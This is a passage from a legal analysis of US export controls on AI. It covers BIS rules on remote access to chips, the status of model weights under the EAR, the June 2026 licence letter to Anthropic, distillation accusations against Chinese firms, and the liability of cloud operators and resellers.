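The part that applies to a later change of customer is more doubtful. BIS can argue that a machine tool switched from making car parts to missile parts has changed its end use without moving. But a chip that trains a chatbot for a Malaysian company one month and for a Chinese-owned one the next is doing the same work, and only the customer and its ownership have changed. An operator could reasonably say that it has sold the same service to a different customer, and could add that this is exactly what the Remote Access Security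 Act was meant to regulate. The 90-day requirement is more doubtful still, because it applies even when the customer stays the same.

BIS could achieve much of this with less legal risk by attaching conditions to export licences. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), published three days after the House vote, set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. One required the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A company that accepts a licence on such terms would find it hard to dispute them later. Most shipments to the five countries now need a licence, so BIS could attach similar conditions to those licences. It could then still control much of the rental business in South-East Asia if a court rejected its argument about changes of end use.

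The rule would be difficult to challenge in court because Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS's work under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to ask federal courts to set aside an agency's rules. The exemption also covers the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect, so BIS could apply this one immediately and invite comments afterwards.

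Companies can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but courts rarely accept the second argument. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was unlikely to succeed, because it would have to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Such a limit is hard to find here because ECRA doesn't mention remote access.

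A company that BIS had already penalised might have a better chance, because it could dispute the rule's validity in its defence. Few cloud operators are likely to risk a penalty to do this while they need BIS's permission to buy more chips.

### Is remote access worth controlling?

BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help a foreign military or intelligence service, for example with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Another argument is that the controls should be consistent. Rented chips can train the same model as owned ones, so if the United States has good reason to stop a Chinese company buying them, it has nearly as good a reason to stop the company renting them in a nearby country.

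This is persuasive to anyone who already accepts the controls on chips, but not to those who think the controls are a mistake.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the House bill to cost American business more than $206 million, counting both compliance and income lost in foreign markets. That was the level in 2025 at which federal law requires special attention to burdens on the private sector. The estimate does not apply to the November 2026 rule, which covers fewer technologies but also imposes duties on foreign companies. The office assumed that BIS would need seven more employees to finish the regulations, process applications and identify unlicensed exporters, which seems very few for a worldwide control on cloud customers.

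The United States may also lose some influence. Tan saw advantages in allowing rentals because American authorities could watch developers and cut them off later. They can do neither if a developer moves to Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. How much this matters depends on how good the Chinese alternatives are. If a developer can get equivalent computing power at home, the rule mainly changes which companies it pays.

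The US government seems to have been divided over the rule. In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS also repeats the government's aim of spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial use.

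The exclusion of data centres in the United States is hard to justify if the danger lies in the finished model, because a model trained in Virginia is as useful to a foreign military as one trained in Malaysia. The exclusion makes more sense if the aim is to keep the work where American authorities can see it and intervene. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the president has recently talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad. This would fit that aim, but it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

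## Do export controls cover model weights?

Since November 2026, no entry on the US control list has specifically covered model weights. BIS created such an entry in January 2025 but never enforced it. A developer that sends weights abroad today mostly has to follow the rules for ordinary commercial software, which depend on who receives the file and what they will do with it.

### The control of January 2025

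The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and appeared on the Commerce Control List under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre can now offer Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24 would need just over two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even at constant peak speed.

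BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required developers to get a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from the listed places could receive weights without an individual licence if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

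The control did not apply to open weights, which anyone can download. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that open model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt, even though it was over the basic threshold. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model. Developers could make the comparison with the best open model themselves or ask BIS for a ruling.

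Weights made abroad could also fall under 4E091. BIS treated a data centre as a kind of factory and the weights as its product, so a model that a French company trained in France on American chips could be subject to the EAR. The control still applied if the model was fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) or compressed.

BIS also set security conditions for data centre companies that wanted a general approval to import chips. They had to store covered weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. An interface fast enough to leak all the weights within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes per second.

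### Red flag 28

A cloud provider that helps train a model usually doesn't send the weights anywhere, because the customer downloads them. BIS therefore added a 28th item to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that an exporter should resolve before going ahead. It applied when a provider supplied computing power to help train a covered model for a company from neither the United States nor one of its 18 listed partners.

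BIS reasoned that the customer would probably export the finished weights to a country for which a licence was required. If the customer did so without one, the provider "will have aided and abetted in a violation of the EAR". The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

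National Law Review describes the effect as an indirect restriction on cloud services to Chinese developers. In the example chain, the cloud operator in Malaysia could have faced a penalty over a tenant's file that the operator had never seen. This was possible only if the weights were subject to the EAR, and the weights of a model trained in Malaysia were subject to it only because of the provision on foreign-made weights.

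BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, the same week companies were due to start complying, so no company ever had to obtain a licence under 4E091. Holland & Knight reports that when BIS deleted the entry in November 2026, it also deleted the provision on foreign-made weights.

If the tenant in the example chain lawfully trains a very large model in Malaysia, it can therefore generally send the weights to its parent in China without an American licence. The United States still controls the chips used for the training.

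### Are weights software or technology?

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and a file of weights does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The EAR define software as programs, which are instructions a computer can carry out, but weights are numbers that a separate program reads. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

BIS treated model weights as technology in 2025 under entry 4E091, where the E marks a technology entry. Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, about a model made by the American developer Anthropic, also concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology.

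Whether weights count as technology or as something closer to object code matters most for foreign employees in the United States. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. If weights are technology, giving a copy to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to China, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

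BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. An engineer who has permission to open a model's weights but never does so has therefore not received them.

The question has little practical effect at the moment, because most developers don't need a licence to release weights to a Chinese national. It would matter again if BIS brought back a dedicated control. The 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and the 18 listed partners, so American developers could have kept their foreign researchers.

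### Sending a private copy

Without 4E091, the weights of an ordinary commercial model probably fall under EAR99, the class for items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own. An exporter can send EAR99 items to most countries, including China, without a licence. It needs one if the destination is under a broad embargo, as Iran is, or if the recipient's Entity List entry covers all items under the EAR. It also needs one if it knows of a prohibited use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or work for certain foreign military-intelligence services.

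The cloud operator needs a licence before it can rent the tenant 800 H100s in Malaysia. But an American developer that had trained a frontier model in Virginia could send the tenant the finished weights without one, as long as the tenant was not on the Entity List and the developer knew of no prohibited use. The law gives developers little reason to withhold the weights, but few would want to send them, because a customer with the weights no longer has to pay for access.

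If the tenant were on the Entity List, the developer would normally need a licence, and sending the file without one would be a violation even if the developer didn't know about the listing. BIS would then have to set a fine for transferring a file that may never have had a price.

### Lambda Research

BIS has not published a penalty for sending model weights. The closest parallel is its settlement with Lambda Research, an American maker of optical and lighting design software. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes the case, which BIS announced on 2 October 2026. Lambda sold programs that were EAR99, or believed to be, to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and SiCarrier, a Chinese company. Both buyers were on the Entity List for at least part of the period from April 2021 to August 2025. BIS alleged 66 violations.

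| What Lambda supplied | Customer | Alleged violations |
|---|---|---|
| USB keys containing software | Huawei Japan | 5 |
| Annual maintenance and support subscriptions | Huawei Japan | 6 |
| Automatic updates to TracePro, a design program | Huawei Japan | 42 |
| Automatic updates to OSLO, another program | Huawei Japan | 5 |
| Automatic updates to TracePro | SiCarrier | 7 |
| Software, without a statement that BIS requires from certain buyers | A laboratory at Sun Yat-sen University | 1 |

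Fifty-four of the 66 alleged violations were automatic updates, each of which BIS counted as a separate export. BIS added SiCarrier to the list in December 2024, after SiCarrier had received its software licences, and still counted the updates Lambda sent afterwards. A developer that gave a customer model weights and then sent an improved version every month could build up violations in the same way if BIS listed the customer.

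BIS treated the USB keys as "access information" because they let Huawei Japan open the software. By the same reasoning, a developer could violate the EAR by giving a listed company the password to encrypted weights it already had. Using a reseller would not avoid the violation either, at least when the paperwork names the final customer, as Lambda's did.

Lambda agreed to a penalty of $2 million, but BIS suspended payment for a year and will waive it if the company keeps to the settlement and commits no further violations. Lambda must also audit its own procedures and put at least two trained people in charge of export compliance.

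The case is a settlement, so no judge has tested BIS's reasoning. Legal 500 includes cloud access among the services that can cause trouble once a customer is listed. That may be prudent, but the updates in this case were files that Lambda sent to its customers, and in older opinions, BIS treated a program that stays on the seller's server differently.

### Publishing weights

A developer can publish its weights without a licence. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes material that the developer has made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, whoever downloads it. A developer may therefore break the law by sending a file to one listed company, but not by posting the same file publicly, even if that company downloads it.

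The exclusion has a reasonable basis. Export controls cannot keep public information from a particular country, and requiring a licence to publish it would raise free speech problems under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. BIS avoided the issue in 2025 by exempting intentional publication.

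Nobody can recall model weights once they have been published or sent privately. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The exclusion for published weights does not cover a limited release. A developer has not published its weights if it shares them with fifty selected partners on condition that the partners do not pass them on.

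### Hosting weights on a foreign server

Developers often place a model in a foreign data centre to serve nearby customers faster. Copying the weights from Virginia to Malaysia, for example, transmits them out of the United States and so appears to be an export. If the weights are classified as EAR99, the export rarely needs a licence unless the company running the server is on the Entity List or the developer knows of a prohibited use.

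Encryption can take the copy outside the definition of an export altogether. Section 734.18 of the EAR sets four conditions for sending or storing technology or software in this way:

- The material is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard or is equally effective.
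- Nobody intentionally stores the material in Russia or an arms-embargoed country.

A developer that keeps an encrypted backup of its weights in Malaysia and holds the only key has therefore not exported them. If it gives the key to someone else, knowing that this will release the weights without a required licence, the EAR treat the transfer of the key much like sending the file.

The exclusion is less helpful for a model in daily use, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights to run it. That leaves a readable copy in Malaysia, so it would be safer to treat this as an export, although the developer can argue that it is both sender and recipient and that no foreign person has seen the weights. If the data centre's staff can copy the weights, the developer may also have released them to the staff's employer.

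Even where sending the weights needs no licence, the data centre may need one for its chips if the developer provides models to Chinese companies, as in the Osaka example.

### Selling access to a model

Most closed developers sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The customer never receives the weights. BIS's opinions of 2009 to 2014 suggest that this is a service outside the EAR, since the program stays on the provider's server. The AI Diffusion Rule was consistent with that view, as it let data centre companies with BIS's general approval sell API access freely unless the United States brought in equivalent restrictions at home.

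In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different position. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), it told Anthropic in a letter of 12 June that the company needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government had reportedly heard of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop the models from helping with hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

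On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The legal basis for the June letter was weak. The letter relied partly on section 744.22, which deals with military-intelligence uses and users in particular countries, but it applied to foreign persons everywhere. Mondaq adds that technology, by definition, must be needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify one for the models. The letter also treated an answer to a prompt as a release of the model, which Harvard Law Review finds a considerable stretch because the user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

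The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published material. That seems doubtful, since the public could use the models but not copy them.

The government could have made a better argument. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose view the essay discusses, has suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. If a model explained to a foreign user how to make a controlled missile part, for example, the provider might have exported controlled technology. But this argument would only justify controls on particular answers, and the June letter applied to whole models.

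An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later. Selling access therefore probably remains outside the EAR in most cases, though an American provider that knows it is supporting a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use may need a licence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that one-off decisions like this can add up to something like a rule without public consultation.

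Such a letter would have a firmer basis if it concerned the weights themselves, because copying a file to a foreign recipient fits the definition of an export much better than answering a prompt does. Now that BIS has removed the general control, a narrow letter may be its quickest way to stop a particular transfer.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model has its own weights but may gain many of the strong model's abilities.

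On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists the six companies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent their requests by several routes and shared bulk-bought premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

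The agencies said this violated the American companies' terms of use and recommended defensive measures. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a common, neutral technique and that American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models.

A breach of a company's terms of use is a matter for that company, which can close the account or sue. BIS would find it hard to treat distillation as an unlicensed export, because the provider sends answers and keeps its weights. BIS could argue that enough answers amount to the model itself. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by comparison with object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing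 source code.

If a company distils another developer's model, BIS could put it on the Entity List. Under the traditional view of remote access, however, the listing would not stop American suppliers from selling model outputs to that company.

The chip controls may do more, because a distiller still needs computing power to train its own model, and some of the named companies rely on foreign data centres for it. Moonshot normally issues a major release every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

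### Possible new controls

If model weights are subject to the EAR, sending prompts to a hosted model could count as remote access to its weights under the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would then give BIS a much better basis for restricting API access, and perhaps for acting against providers that knowingly sell to distillers.

BIS could also create a new control on models without waiting for Congress. Mondaq suggests that the agency could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items with no permanent entry yet, and publish technical criteria for the models it is worried about. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. Anthropic had no such warning in June, when it received the letter three days after launching the models.

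ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October China's Commerce Ministry published 40 proposed additions to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies, many of them concerning AI. The draft would prohibit exporting 14 of these and require licences for the other 26. Chinese companies already have to register before they sell any of the 40 abroad, license them to foreigners or let a foreign company take control of them.

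## Who is liable when a platform's customer breaks the rules?

BIS can charge a platform as well as the customer that misused it, sometimes without showing that the platform knew anything was wrong. A cloud operator's liability depends on which violation BIS alleges and whether the operator needed a licence.

### The charges BIS can bring

Section 764.2 of the EAR lists the possible violations. Platforms have most to fear from these:

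- Committing a violation, under paragraph (a). A company does something that the EAR prohibit, or fails to do something that the EAR or a licence requires.
- Causing, aiding or abetting a violation, under paragraph (b). A company helps someone else to break the rules, or induces, permits or approves it.
- Acting with knowledge of a violation, under paragraph (e). A company deals with an item although it knows that a violation has occurred, or will occur, in connection with it.

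BIS includes licences in paragraph (a), so a company can commit a violation through poor customer checks alone. For example, if a company is bound by the customer-screening condition published in the Federal Register in January 2026, it breaches that condition when it neglects the screening, even if all its customers turn out to be harmless.

Paragraph (e), which the EAR repeat as General Prohibition Ten, covers more than buying and selling. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* lists storing, using, lending, financing and servicing an item among the prohibited acts, and the prohibition applies to foreign companies too. It can therefore cover a data centre owner that stores servers, a bank that finances them and a tenant that uses them. Suppose the server maker in the example chain ships servers to Malaysia in January without a licence, and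 the cloud operator finds out in March. Even if the operator was blameless in January, it risks a charge if it keeps running the servers without BIS's permission.

Managers can be personally liable. BIS charged Trilogy International Associates with three unlicensed exports to Russia, and charged its president, William Michael Johnson, with causing, aiding or abetting the same exports (Visual Compliance, 2018).

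### Liability without knowledge

In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three American signal generators, a type of electronic test equipment, from the German branch of the manufacturer Fluke. It asked for them to be delivered to Frankfurt airport for forwarding to Tehran. Fluke Germany had none in stock and got them from the United States through a Dutch affiliate. The invoices between the Fluke companies stated that the licence was for Germany only, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. Iran Air shipped the generators to Iran a few days later, although nobody had a licence to send them there.

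The Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an unlicensed re-export. An administrative law judge dismissed the charge because the department had not shown that the airline knew it was breaking the law, and thought the errors deserved a warning at most. The official in charge of export controls overruled the judge and imposed the maximum fine of $100,000. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a civil penalty does not require knowledge, but it sent the penalty back because the department had not properly explained the amount.

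FedEx, unlike Iran Air, only carried other people's parcels and did not buy the goods or choose where to send them. In 2017 BIS accused it of 53 violations for delivering aircraft parts and other equipment to two organisations in France and Pakistan that had been on the Entity List for years. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name matched the list exactly, even if the address was the same or nearly the same. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued to establish that BIS could not punish a company for aiding a violation it did not know about.

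In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit ruled against FedEx and upheld strict liability for aiding and abetting. A platform could therefore be penalised for helping a customer break the rules even if it didn't know about the violation. FedEx carries about 15 million packages a day and cannot know much about each one. A cloud operator with only a few dozen large tenants would find it harder to win a court's sympathy.

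The two rulings are weaker precedents than they look. In the FedEx case, the court asked only whether BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, not whether it had read the statute correctly. In the Iran Air case, the court found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency's reasonable interpretation, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. But the Supreme Court left earlier decisions standing, and Congress kept BIS's existing regulations in force when it passed ECRA in 2018. ECRA also lets the department set penalties based on "the culpability of the violator", according to an account of the FedEx ruling on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. That makes sense if Congress expected the department to fine some companies that were barely at fault.

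### When ignorance is a defence

Strict liability helps BIS only if the company needed a licence. A supplier that sends 1,000 H100s to a local company's data centre in Malaysia needs one because of the destination. If it has none, it has broken the rules whatever it believed about the customer. If it sends the same chips to Japan, it needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has knowledge that the data centre serves restricted-country companies above the limit. A supplier that made proper checks but was deceived would have shipped to Japan lawfully.

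Knowledge of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true, and BIS has never defined "high probability" as a percentage. A company cannot avoid liability by deliberately staying ignorant. BIS calls this "self-blinding" in its general guidance for exporters and warns them not to cut off information that would normally reach them. An operator is self-blinding if it tells its sales staff not to record who owns a customer, but not if it asks for the customer's registration documents and receives a convincing forgery.

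Most real cases would probably fall between the two. Suppose the tenant's documents show a Singapore parent, but its engineers nearly always log in from Hangzhou. This proves little, because a Singapore company can employ people in China. If the reseller also refuses to name the tenant's shareholders and a Chinese company pays the bills, the operator would struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability.

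Under the older guidance, exporters also had no general duty to investigate a customer unless they noticed a red flag. The November 2026 rule is stricter with suppliers because it presumes knowledge when a data centre will not answer questions about its customers.

### Cadence, Bosch and Exyte

Cadence ignored warning signs about a customer. The company admitted 61 violations in its 2025 settlement with BIS over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 and bought through an alias, Central South CAD Center. According to US prosecutors, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

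Since the university was on the list, Cadence would have needed a licence even if the alias had fooled everyone. The employees' knowledge mattered because it exposed the company to criminal charges. When a cloud operator serves an unlisted Chinese company, its knowledge also determines whether it has committed a civil violation under section 744.24. An email like the one at Cadence could supply most of the evidence.

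Bosch, a German company, reached a settlement in June 2026 over sales of foreign-made goods to Huawei. The sales came under the EAR because the United States claims control over some products made abroad if American technology or equipment played a certain part in making them. National Law Review notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the version of this principle that covers AI chips, so a Malaysian operator cannot avoid the controls by arguing that its hardware has never been in America.

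The 2026 case against Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, is closer in form to the charge a reseller might face. BIS alleged that Exyte had caused an in-country transfer, and it would probably make the same allegation against a company that arranges access to chips it does not hold. But Exyte's case did not involve rented computing power, so BIS did not have to argue that equipment had been transferred while staying in the same rack with the same owner.

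All three companies settled, so no judge ruled on BIS's arguments.

### Treasury sanctions on services

Cloud providers were subject to Treasury sanctions long before BIS turned its attention to remote access. The EAR mainly control items, whereas sanctions often cover services directly. Willkie (2016) describes the Iran rules, which forbid Americans anywhere in the world to supply goods or services to Iran, directly or indirectly. An American provider that rents a server to a company in Tehran has supplied a service, so Treasury doesn't have to show that anything was exported or transferred.

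In 2021 the German software company SAP settled with US authorities, partly because its cloud businesses had let about 2,360 users in Iran access services hosted in the United States. Microsoft's 2023 settlement is more relevant to resellers. Microsoft paid the US Treasury about $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea. It had sold much of the software and services through other companies, and often lacked complete information about the final customers. Its screening also missed some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and some subsidiaries of sanctioned companies.

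Microsoft paid BIS about $350,000 in the same settlement. BIS alleged that employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary caused another Microsoft company to sell licences that gave restricted Russian organisations access to software. The company making the sale and the people who knew the customer were in different parts of the group, as they often are in large cloud businesses.

Treasury has also pursued companies for what happened further down a chain of contracts. In 2019 it fined the American firm Apollo $210,600, according to Winston & Strawn. Apollo had leased three aircraft engines to a company in the United Arab Emirates, which subleased them to a Ukrainian airline. The airline then installed them on an aircraft belonging to a sanctioned Sudanese company. If the engines were servers, Apollo would be the cloud operator and the Emirati company the reseller. The fine seems fairly reasonable,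 because Apollo owned the engines throughout and could have written a lease that let it inspect their use.

Sanctions law doesn't always impose strict liability. Willkie describes a $4 million penalty against Epsilon Electronics, an American company that sold goods to a distributor in the Emirates that did business in Iran. According to Steptoe, the rule on sales through third countries required Treasury to show "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods were meant for Iran. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than actual knowledge, and Epsilon would have had reason to know if it had looked at the distributor's business.

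These rules are of limited use against the tenant in the example chain. The United States has no general embargo on services to China, so Treasury's rules allow an American provider to serve an unsanctioned Chinese company. The rules apply even less directly to a Malaysian provider, although it can be liable for causing an American company to break sanctions. BIS had to find another way to cover large-scale rentals to unsanctioned Chinese companies.

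### Who could be charged in the example chain

Suppose in early 2027 the server maker sends new servers to the cloud operator in Malaysia, which has no American parent. The operator lets the tenant use 800 H100s through the reseller, and none of them has a licence.

| Company | Most likely charge | Must BIS prove knowledge? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Exporting chips destined for a data centre over the limit | Yes, with help from the presumption | Whether an ordinary sale can count as aiding a customer's later violation |
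| Server maker | Re-exporting to Malaysia without a destination licence | No | How closely it must follow the servers' use after delivery |
| Data centre owner | Aiding the operator, or storing the servers with knowledge of a violation | Only for storing | Whether supplying space and power is enough to count as aid |
| Cloud operator | Making an in-country transfer without a licence | Yes, under section 744.24 | Whether a change of customer is a transfer at all |
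| Reseller | Causing or aiding the operator's violation | No | Whether it is liable if the operator did not know about the tenant |
| Tenant | Causing the violation, or using the chips with knowledge of it | Only for using | The same question as for the reseller |

The server maker faces the simplest case, but the operator made the decision the rule is meant to prevent. The data centre owner's liability is less clear. WilmerHale read the new requirement as applying to anyone "in possession of, or responsible for" the hardware, which could include a landlord whose building houses the servers. National Law Review refers instead to the owner, operator or other party "making the transfer". A landlord that doesn't choose the tenants makes no transfer, though BIS could still accuse it of aiding one.

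If the operator knows who the tenant is, it has committed a violation, and the landlord may be strictly liable for helping even if it did not know. BIS might never bring such a case, but a landlord's lawyers and lenders would still have to consider the risk.

The opposite problem arises when a tenant hides its Chinese parent so well that the operator's careful checks find nothing. Morrison Foerster describe the licence requirement as depending on what the exporter, re-exporter or transferor knows. On that description, the operator needed no licence and committed no violation, so BIS would struggle to show that the tenant had caused or aided one. In National Law Review's wording, a licence is required where "a party" has knowledge, so the tenant's own knowledge might be enough if it counts as a party. BIS could avoid the question by charging the tenant with evasion, or with making false statements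 if its lies reached the agency through the operator's records.

The operator's ignorance may also protect it less in Malaysia than in Japan. Transferring these chips within Malaysia requires a licence even if no restricted-country company is involved, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. If letting a new customer use the chips is an in-country transfer, a Malaysian operator might need a licence for that reason alone, and an honest mistake about the customer would be no defence. Taken literally, this would require a licence even to sign up a local hospital. BIS probably did not intend that, since it describes a transfer as occurring when the chips go from a permitted use to a prohibited one. But the use is prohibited only if the operator has knowledge, so the reasoning is somewhat circular, and BIS should clarify this in the final rule.

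The Remote Access Security Act would remove some of these difficulties, because BIS could charge an operator with giving access without having to describe a change of customer as a transfer of chips.

### Parent companies and the Affiliates Rule

A listed Chinese company can often do business through a subsidiary that is not on the Entity List. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), BIS traditionally did not extend a listing to a legally separate subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 changed this by applying the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

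BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). It had suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China, and announced the extension on the last day of that period, 9 November 2026. The rule will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions screening, explains how BIS would count ownership. If one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, the total is 50% and the rule covers the firm. If that firm owns half of a second one, the rule covers the second too, although the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25%. The rule does not extend upwards from a listed subsidiary to an unlisted parent. Because the rule is based on ownership, a listed company that controls a firm's board but owns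 only 40% of its shares does not bring the firm under the rule.

The suspension makes little difference to large rentals, because section 744.24 applies whether or not anyone in the tenant's group is listed. It matters more for model weights. Suppose an American developer wants to send ordinary commercial weights to the Singapore tenant, which is 60% owned by a Chinese company whose listing covers all items under the EAR. During the suspension, the developer generally needs no licence unless it knows of a prohibited use or the tenant is acting as a front for its parent. If the Affiliates Rule returns, the developer will need a licence, and it will be liable for sending the weights without one even if it failed to discover the 60% stake.

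The rule would also require an exporter to get a licence before going ahead if it knew that listed parties owned part of a company but could not find out how much. That would be a heavy burden for a small developer but fairly routine for a large cloud company that already screens for Treasury's similar 50% rule.

### Should the platform be liable?

Holding only the tenant liable may have little effect, even though the tenant knows who its parent is and what it is doing with the chips, and the operator may know neither. The tenant may be a Singapore company with few assets and a parent beyond the reach of American courts. If BIS puts it on the Entity List, its owners can register another company, and by then they may also have the finished weights.

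A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor can by refusing to sign false accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argues that the law should make gatekeepers liable only when penalties on the wrongdoer are insufficient and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to refuse. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably and detect it at reasonable cost.

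Cloud operators clearly meet the first part of this test, because the tenant is hard to punish and the operator earns more by keeping it than by turning it away. It is less certain that they can stop the misconduct. An operator can close an account in minutes, but the tenant can go elsewhere. A tenant could also rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, for a total of 2,100 chips, or about 33 million TPP, while each operator stayed below the limit. None of them would normally know about the other rentals. Training one large model across three sites would be harder, but the tenant could train three smaller ones.

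An operator knows exactly how many chips a customer is using and for how long. Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that non-confidential information, most of which operators already have, can also reveal whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. With some effort, an operator can usually find out where a direct customer and its parent have their headquarters. It is far less likely to discover whom the customer is working for. If a Singapore consultancy trains a model for a Beijing bank, the chips do the same calculations as they would for a Singapore bank, and the consultancy, not the operator, holds the contract.

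Assaf Hamdani, in *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003), warned that strict liability can drive honest customers out of a market when gatekeepers can't tell them from dishonest ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that each customer would bring an operator $2 million in profit, but one in ten is a front for a restricted-country company, and the operator must pay a $40 million penalty for each front it serves. Without checks, the expected penalty per customer is $4 million (10% of $40 million), which exceeds the profit, so the operator turns everyone away, including the nine in ten who are honest.

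Suppose the operator can run checks that catch four out of five fronts and never reject an honest customer. Of every 100 applicants, the 90 honest ones and two of the ten fronts pass. The chance that a customer who has passed is a front is 2 ÷ 92, or about 2.2%, and the expected penalty falls to about $870,000. This is less than the profit, so the operator will run the checks and accept those who pass. If the checks catch only half the fronts, five pass along with the 90 honest customers. The chance rises to 5 ÷ 95, or about 5.3%, and the expected penalty of $2.1 million is again more than the profit.

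Strict liability can therefore work quite well for facts that operators can check reliably, which should include where a direct customer is headquartered. Operators have poor checks on a customer's own clients, so strict liability there mostly encourages them to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection. Some supporters of the chip controls might welcome such refusals, but they would work against the government's aim of spreading American technology.

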